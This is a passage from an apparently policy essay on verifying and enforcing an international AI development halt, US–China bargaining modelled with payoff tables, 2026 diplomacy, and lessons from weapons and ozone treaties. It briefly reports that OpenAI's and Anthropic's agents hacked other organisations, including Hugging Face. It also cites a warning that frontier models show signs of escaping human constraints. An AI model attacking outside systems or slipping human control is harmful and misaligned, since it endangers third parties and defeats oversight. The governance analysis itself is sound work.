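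Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Relatively few people have the skills to do such research. Scher's speculative estimate is that a legal ban would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid illegal work.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Auditors could work full-time at AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Companies could have several employees from different departments sign regular statements that no banned research was under way, so that hiding a project would require more people to lie.

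AI systems that do research would make breaches harder to detect. A government can interview a scientist, but anyone with a copy of a capable model could run it in private. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

An employee may know about a project that no satellite can detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for reporting secret AI projects, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and isolate it from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors also talk to staff regularly in person, so that employees do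 not have to find a safe way to make contact.

Inspectors must be able to follow up a tip before anyone can remove the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state has no right to refuse it. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

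No state has ever used this power. It may have deterred some violations, but governments may also be reluctant to accuse one another in public or to reveal how they got their information. An AI treaty could make surprise visits routine so that a request would not amount to an accusation. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, gave each side 18 inspections a year.

### What do the weapons treaties show?

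Unlike the chemical treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. Under it, governments send yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks. A support unit with three full-time staff helps handle the paperwork.

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet its Biopreparat programme employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991 and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Wasil and colleagues recount that Western governments learned the programme's scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. States later negotiated a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said that violators could still hide their work at undeclared sites, and worried that the checks might expose companies' secrets.

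The chemical treaty has done better at detection. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, but the treaty's inspectors found the violations. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council, and years later nobody had held the Syrian government to account.

Large training runs resemble chemical production in some ways, because they need big sites and specialised equipment. AI research is closer to biology, because a small team can do it with equipment that is legal for other purposes. The American objection of 2001 would therefore apply to it as well. Under a halt agreement, training would probably be much easier to check than research.

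The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Earlier and weaker systems missed some secret facilities, but in each case the country abandoned the programme, or others discovered it, before it had produced a weapon. The sample is small, however, and excludes any violations that remain undetected.

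All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for the more important long-range missiles. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that has the legal powers to expand quickly. This would let governments test the methods and get used to inspectors while the stakes are lower. The advice is good if AI progress leaves governments enough time, as the nuclear powers had.

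### How likely must detection be?

A simple model can illustrate how strong the checks need to be. Suppose that a state gains G if it breaks an agreement without being caught and loses L if others catch it. If p is the probability of detection, the state's average gain from cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

A state that complies neither gains nor loses anything, so cheating is not worthwhile when p is at least G / (G + L). The numbers below are invented.

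| Gain from an undetected breach (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 990 | 30 | 97% |
| 90 | 270 | 25% |

A breach that produced a slightly better commercial model might fit the first row. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over its rivals would be closer to the third, where even a good inspection system might not deter it. As the last row shows, states can make up for weaker detection with heavier penalties, but the penalties have to grow as fast as the gain from a breach.

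Several imperfect methods can add up to a strong system. If each has a 25% chance of detecting a breach and they work independently, five together have a 76% chance, and thirteen would reach 97%. In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government careful enough to hide a building from satellites would probably choose its staff carefully too.

In the model, G is a benefit, but it would be small for a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence, so shared scientific assessment of that risk could make an agreement easier to enforce. The model also depends on timely detection. If others discovered the project only after it had succeeded, they might no longer be able to impose any penalty.

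### How governments could lose the means to check

Checks that would work today may not work in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at MIRI, describes fifteen ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to track, or states learn to defeat monitoring | Difficult for the spread of chips, possible for monitoring |
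| Thresholds | Training needs less compute, or works across many small sites | Almost impossible for better algorithms, difficult for scattered training |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, or states refuse inspections | Difficult for dependence, possible for the other two |

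These problems can make one another worse. For example, untracked chips matter more when developers need fewer of them. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. Work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 after two years at the lower rate, or after about seven months at the higher rate. Satellites can usually find a project with 10,000 chips, but one with 1,000 would fit into a building that looks much like any other.

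Breaches would become much harder to detect once someone had trained a model that was dangerous or could build dangerous successors. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a developer that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it had done so. Inspectors would have to monitor how people used chips everywhere, including in very small clusters, and Barnett thinks this might be impossible.

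Nobody knows in advance where these points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments would track chips, fund better monitoring tools, require developers to report new capabilities and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The United States and China would also start sharing information about their large data centres. None of these measures would stop AI development, and Barnett considers their costs relatively small.

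Several of these steps would also help under less demanding agreements. A conditional treaty needs a chip register, and even a shared assessment would be better if developers had to report what their models can do. The advice to use export controls to keep chip production concentrated is more questionable, because such controls also encourage rival suppliers.

Barnett acknowledges that these measures matter less to governments that would accept weaker assurance, such as legal liability or company reports. But for a halt agreement, waiting could mean that the checks eventually stop working.

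### What could other states do about a breach?

Many suspected breaches would be small or unclear, such as a missing record or a late report. START I had a joint commission for disputes of this kind, made up of American and Soviet (later Russian) diplomats, officers and technical experts. It met in private several times a year and decided by consensus, and the two countries settled their disagreements.

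The same approach broke down under New START when relations worsened. Russia refused inspections from August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on weapons, but without inspections it was harder to confirm that they did.

An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure. A government that seized a very large monitored data centre could exceed the halt agreement's training limit in less time than the chemical treaty's council has to review an inspection request. One training run just over the limit would probably not produce a superintelligence, so other states would have longer to react, but they might have only weeks or months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips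 and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

A quick first response would be to switch off the disputed chips while inspectors investigated. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort for monitored sites, since chips without power cannot train anything and inspectors can confirm that the power is off. A shutdown would harm any hospitals or businesses that depended on the site, and it would need the cooperation of the government that controlled the site.

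If a company broke the rules without its government's help, national law might be enough. Officials could fine the company or seize its illegal chips, two of the penalties in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan. Other countries would still have to decide whether to believe that the government had known nothing.

The usual tools against a government are economic sanctions and an end to chip sales, and both work slowly. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work and the deal that limited it. A country cut off from new chips could keep using its old ones for years, and a country that makes its own would suffer much less. Responses should also be proportionate to the breach. Wasil and colleagues point out that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a milder response than a forbidden training run.

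The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions or military force, but the United States and China, the countries most capable of a serious breach, could veto either. They could also protect a friendly government, as Russia protected Syria. Their vetoes in the draft halt agreement's Executive Council would have the same effect.

Monitoring tools could also be used for punishment, for example if a central authority could switch off chips remotely. Baker and colleagues warn that this could concentrate power and recommend that several parties approve any such action. Shared approval protects countries from abuse but gives a violator's allies another chance to block a response.

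### Cyberattacks and military force

Because of these weaknesses, the draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues lets countries go beyond diplomacy and sanctions if those fail. Parties could then take protective action to disrupt a superintelligence project, which could mean cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. This would apply to countries outside the agreement as well as to members that broke it.

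Barnett compares such action to the most extreme measures states have taken to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. The paper recognises that leaders might be unwilling to commit to it, but argues that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the halt. An essay in AI Frontiers suggests cyberattacks on training runs and sabotage of chip suppliers if either the United States or China refused inspections, but warns that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

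An attack would be most useful before a project had finished training a dangerous model, since afterwards copies might exist elsewhere. But the evidence would also be weakest then, because inspectors might have seen only a suspicious building or an unexplained shipment of chips. Governments have gone to war over mistaken intelligence before, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

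The danger would be greatest between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in either country could start the kind of war an AI agreement is supposed to help prevent. A government that thought AI much less dangerous than Scher and colleagues do would have good reason not to attack.

Rivals would know this, so the threat of force might deter them less than its severity suggests. Suppose a state in the model above expects others to carry out a penalty of 30 only one time in three. Its expected loss if caught falls from 30 to 10, and the detection rate needed to deter a breach worth 10 rises from 25% to 50%.

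## Would the United States and China agree?

Nobody could safely force the United States or China to keep an AI agreement, so both would have to prefer keeping it to racing. Each country's preference depends on what it expects to gain by racing, how much it fears losing control of AI, and what it thinks the other will do.

### When does holding back pay?

Suppose each country either races to build more capable AI or holds back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gets ahead and scores 10, while the other scores -30. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each scores -5 because of the haste and tension. The numbers are invented. In each cell, the American score comes first and the Chinese score second.

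| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **United States races** | 10, −30 | −5, −5 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (10 instead of 0) or races (−5 instead of −30). China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoners' dilemma, which RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses as its model. A promise to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

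The first table leaves out loss of control. Suppose that losing control of an AI system would lower each country's payoff by 100, whichever country built it, and that each country that races adds 15 percentage points to the chance of this happening. Each country's expected payoff then falls by 15 if one country races and by 30 if both do.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −45, −5 |
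| **United States races** | −5, −45 | −35, −35 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (−35 instead of −45). But if China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each can catch a rabbit alone. The two stable outcomes are that both countries hold back or both race. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In the essay, part of the "stag" is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

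The same technology can involve both games. In an example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state loses 1 by building nuclear weapons but takes 2 from its rival if it gets them first. Both states therefore build them and end up worse off. When each side can destroy the other, deciding whether to use the weapons is closer to a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, each country needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back. With the numbers in the second table, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that China will too. This threshold falls as the danger from racing rises.

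| Risk of losing control added by each racing country | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | Race, whatever the other does |
| 12 points | Hold back if at least 87% sure that the other will |
| 15 points | Hold back if at least 67% sure |
| 20 points | Hold back if at least 33% sure |
| More than 25 points | Hold back, whatever the other does |

If the gain from getting ahead were larger than the loss from falling behind, the same model could produce a game of chicken, in which each country races only if it expects the other to hold back.

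Martin and Kelly's view that mutual restraint is rational for both countries holds in the second table but not in the first. Even in the second, restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too, a condition Wagman states explicitly. Martin and Kelly's proposal for rules that outsiders can audit is one way to provide that confidence.

### Which table is closer to the truth?

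Rendall and colleagues discuss several assumptions that bear on whether the two countries would agree, including whether the winner of a race could turn a technological lead into lasting dominance. If so, the gain from racing could outweigh even a serious risk of disaster. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think spying would soon erase any lead.

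Agreement also depends on how leaders compare falling behind with losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid trailing a rival. In the second table, if falling behind meant a loss of 60 instead of 30, the United States would have to be 89% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

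Leaders also have to believe the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. A government that thinks this way will act as if the first table were correct, and a rival that accepts the danger will then have reason to race too.

The last assumption is that the other side is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the idea almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China. But China does compete hard in AI generally. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's latest five-year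 plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

A mistaken belief about this could become self-fulfilling, because China may start to race if it concludes that the United States is already racing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That reasoning is consistent with both tables. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that, on an optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change Bessent's answer, though on a pessimistic reading it would not.

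### What did the two governments announce, and what did they write down?

Official talks on AI resumed in 2026. In a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander trace the resumption to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. A Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. They signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

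In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan. The governments also held a first round of AI talks, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But on 24 September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

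The visit produced written commitments, although each government published its own text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's version, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the commitments are not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. The Chinese text says "AI". Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

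The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

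Neither agreement appears in China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi said that the countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not report that Trump accepted this. It also omits the AI dialogue promised for November in the September texts. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

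### What can a political commitment do?

The September texts are political commitments, which fall between a shared assessment and a treaty. They would score low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' scales.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They don't limit AI or provide any means of enforcement or verification, but they could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent a dangerous response if Chinese officials answered and believed what they heard. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from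 his American counterpart.

A commitment can be precise without being legally binding. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states promised 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections on their own territory. By contrast, neither September text defines an AI incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and adding both would be an easy improvement.

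In the first payoff table, such promises achieve nothing, because a country does better by racing even if its rival keeps its word. In the second, a promise could in principle make both sides confident enough to hold back. But a country that secretly planned to race would make the same promise, since it would also do better if its rival held back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. Actions that a racing country would avoid, such as reporting an embarrassing accident or admitting inspectors, are therefore better evidence of an intention to hold back than promises are.

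The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was an especially easy promise. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and would have done so without it. The two sides negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement.

### What do the governments and the laboratories want?

The White House has opposed joint rules more consistently than it has opposed controls on AI. In September 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. But in June 2026, the administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.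 The Center for American Progress says the administration has also built a secret system that amounts to licensing for American frontier models. This suggests that the government is willing to restrict its own companies but wants to set the terms itself.

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. According to the Center for American Progress, a post from China's state broadcaster around the start of September set out two principles for talks: the countries should distinguish genuine security threats from competition, and the United States should first show that any rules would apply to its own companies. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves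 itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay is good evidence that party members can now discuss the danger openly within the party, but weaker evidence that China would admit foreign inspectors. China risks little by endorsing global oversight while the United States refuses it. But Beijing also has a selfish reason to care, since an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably fear mistakes by an American laboratory more than mistakes by their own companies.

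Several leading laboratories have asked governments to help them slow down. In July, AI company employees published an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify a mechanism for doing this. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

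In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed letting governments block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because limits could make it harder for newer companies to catch up, but a self-interested company can still be right about the risk.

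The laboratories' own pauses have been modest, and one company's pause gains little time if its competitors continue. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

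Not all technology executives want a slower pace. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calling for action to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". They say the technology industry has done much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China. Some of the industry's leaders now ask governments to restrain it.

### How ambitious should the talks be?

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining. Each side would share how it tests models and reduces specific risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its safety measures conditional on what the other does. They also worry about who attends. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly political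 and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

Parallel action works for measures that help a country whatever its rival does, such as better containment, but it does not solve the problem in the second table, where each country wants to hold back only if the other does. Chris McGuire, a former American official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, would therefore seek some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo prefers a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

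The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address the pace of development directly and proposed five outcomes. The governments achieved one of them and part of another.

| Proposed result | What the September texts contained |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent safety concerns | A channel for AI incidents |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | No definition |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, due to continue in November |
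| A joint commitment to publish research on alignment and control | No commitment |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | Separate texts, with no joint statement on the subject |

The proposal to publish safety research would probably be the easiest to add, because neither country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system. Rendall and colleagues mention a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some research on controlling AI may also make models more capable, so officials would still have to decide what was safe to share.

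The technical approach is more likely to continue if relations between the two countries briefly worsen, but it delays any limits. The two approaches could run together, with technical experts meeting regularly while senior officials discuss what evidence would justify slowing down.

### Would China keep its word?

Some critics, including Dodge and Hochberg, expect China to cheat on an AI agreement. One precedent is a 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Such hacking seemed to decline at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It had no inspectors, so it is better evidence about unverified promises than about a treaty with strong checks.

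China has its own reasons to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A political commitment on AI could end when a new president took office. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Other sceptics doubt that Chinese regulators could enforce a treaty at home, even if the leadership meant to keep it. Companies could hide forbidden work, and local officials might protect them to keep jobs and investment. Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

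Chinese enforcement had failed there, but it improved after outsiders found the violation. Forbidden AI training would be harder to detect because it leaves no gas for foreign monitoring stations to measure. China has experience regulating AI, and since 2023 it has required many developers to register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities. But a rule for public services does not necessarily reveal what companies train privately. The United States has a similar weakness. For example, OpenAI failed to notice for days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

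### How does the American lead change the bargain?

A country that expects to win the AI race has less reason to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, use some of it to work on safety, and negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

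The opposite conclusion about timing, according to an essay in Lawfare, is that a truce over powerful military technology makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation can help both powers reach the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. If so, an American lead makes a deal harder. But it also makes a dangerous system more likely to appear first in the United States, which gives China a strong interest in American restraint.

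Chips are the main source of American leverage. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

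Salib would have the United States use this kind of pressure to get a deal, by threatening to throttle trade unless China accepted mutual limits. But China has leverage too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that American chipmakers including Intel, Broadcom and Qualcomm earned more revenue in China than at home. Threats could also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that talk of safety is a cover for keeping China behind.

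MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. This would protect the talks from trade disputes, but it would also remove something valuable the United States could offer. They also oppose pressing China to stop publishing its models for anyone to download, since almost all Chinese models are released this way and Beijing would see the pressure as an attack on its strategy.

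A cap on new training would therefore hurt the United States more, because its companies are ahead, while a ban on releasing dangerous models would hurt China more. An agreement that included both limits might look fairer than either alone. Neither government has shown much interest in such an exchange, and for now both seem more likely to add detail to the September commitments than to accept binding limits.

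### What could other states do?

Other governments could make an agreement easier to reach by hosting talks and providing experts whom both sides trust. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. The network of national institutes, which began without China, would be an obvious place to start. Countries with large markets could also make access depend on safety standards, as Macron has suggested for the Paris Call, so that a company that neglected safety to get ahead would lose customers.

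Other countries could also obstruct an agreement between the United States and China. States that make chips or chipmaking equipment could refuse to help track exports. Countries with plenty of money and electricity could host projects that had become illegal in the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at human-level general AI in 37 countries. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse": when many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten countries each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten did. Few countries can train a frontier model today, but the number will grow if training becomes cheaper.

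Both powers are also gathering partners. China has launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads Pax Silica, a group focused on AI supply chains. Joining one of these groups could draw a country into the rivalry, but countries with ties to both could press for compatible tests and incident reports. If Washington and Beijing refuse to discuss the pace of AI, the Center for American Progress wants other countries, companies and civil society to keep the discussion going, much as the climate movement did when major powers were indifferent or hostile.

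## How would an agreement tighten, loosen or end?

Modest environmental treaties have sometimes led to stricter ones and sometimes taken their place. If the United States and China agree only on modest steps at first, the value of those steps depends partly on which of these happens.

### Why did the ozone treaties tighten?

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. Governments took eleven years to agree on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to little beyond research. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

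The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons (gases used in fire extinguishers). It required rich countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Megumi Seki, then acting head of the treaty's secretariat, described this approach as "start and strengthen" in Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021). The ozone layer is healing and should return to its pre-1980 level by mid-century, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*.

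The Montreal Protocol's design makes it easier to tighten. Experts regularly review the science and the available substitutes. The parties can phase out a listed gas sooner by adopting an "adjustment", which binds all of them without further ratification. Larger changes, such as adding a new gas, require a formal amendment, which each country must ratify.

Negotiators used the ozone treaties as a model for the climate treaties, but the later sequence was much slower.

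| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits agreed | 1987 | 1997 |
| First binding limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Next limits agreed | 1990 | 2012 |
| Next limits in force | 1991 | 2020 |

The second set of climate targets covered the years 2013 to 2020. It took effect only on the last day of that period, because enough countries had to ratify it first. By then, governments had moved on to the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target.

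Treaty design explains only part of the difference. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that seriously harmed the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the contrast to how Americans perceived the costs and benefits of each treaty. Daniel Magraw replies that this comparison downplays important differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that Britain moved in the opposite direction, from reluctance to limit ozone-depleting gases to active support for limits on greenhouse gases.

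Free-riding is also a greater problem for the climate than for the ozone layer. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) explains that a country that cuts its greenhouse gases helps the whole world but bears the cost itself, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. Replacing CFCs was cheap enough that a rich country could expect to gain from it even if some other countries kept using them.

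Limiting AI development would be expensive, as cutting greenhouse gases is. But a government that expected to lose control of its own AI systems would have a selfish reason to accept limits, much as the United States had with CFCs. If governments doubted the danger, they would see mostly costs, and a weak first agreement would probably stay weak.

### What can good compliance hide?

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that are easy to keep. By the 1990s, many scholars had noticed that states usually comply even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Some concluded that states need better advice and more transparency rather than stronger enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra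 that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because cheating gains a state almost nothing. In one model, two countries charge each other 100% tariffs when they do not cooperate. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a cheater faces high tariffs for two periods. The deepest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37%, and then only if the punishment never ends.

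Downs and colleagues consider even the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite research suggesting that it wrote down reductions polluters were already willing to make, and most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries had ratified it. This criticism fits the original text better than the later phase-outs. But the treaty's later development also supports their argument, because the measures supporting compliance grew stronger as the treaty became more demanding. In 1990, when the parties first tightened the limits, they created a fund for developing countries and an interim procedure for violations. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

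A modest agreement can also fail to develop. Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

Rules on oil pollution from tankers worked better once governments regulated the ships' equipment instead of their discharges. From 1954, states limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were many times the limit. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and could detain it if it did not, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly every owner complied. A limit on chips is similarly easier to enforce than a rule about how an AI system behaves, provided that inspectors can find the chips and impose a heavy penalty.

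By this reasoning, even if the US and Chinese governments used their new channel for AI incidents perfectly, that would be weak evidence of whether either would obey a limit on training. A small limit that made a leading developer do something it would otherwise have avoided, such as delaying a profitable model, would be better evidence.

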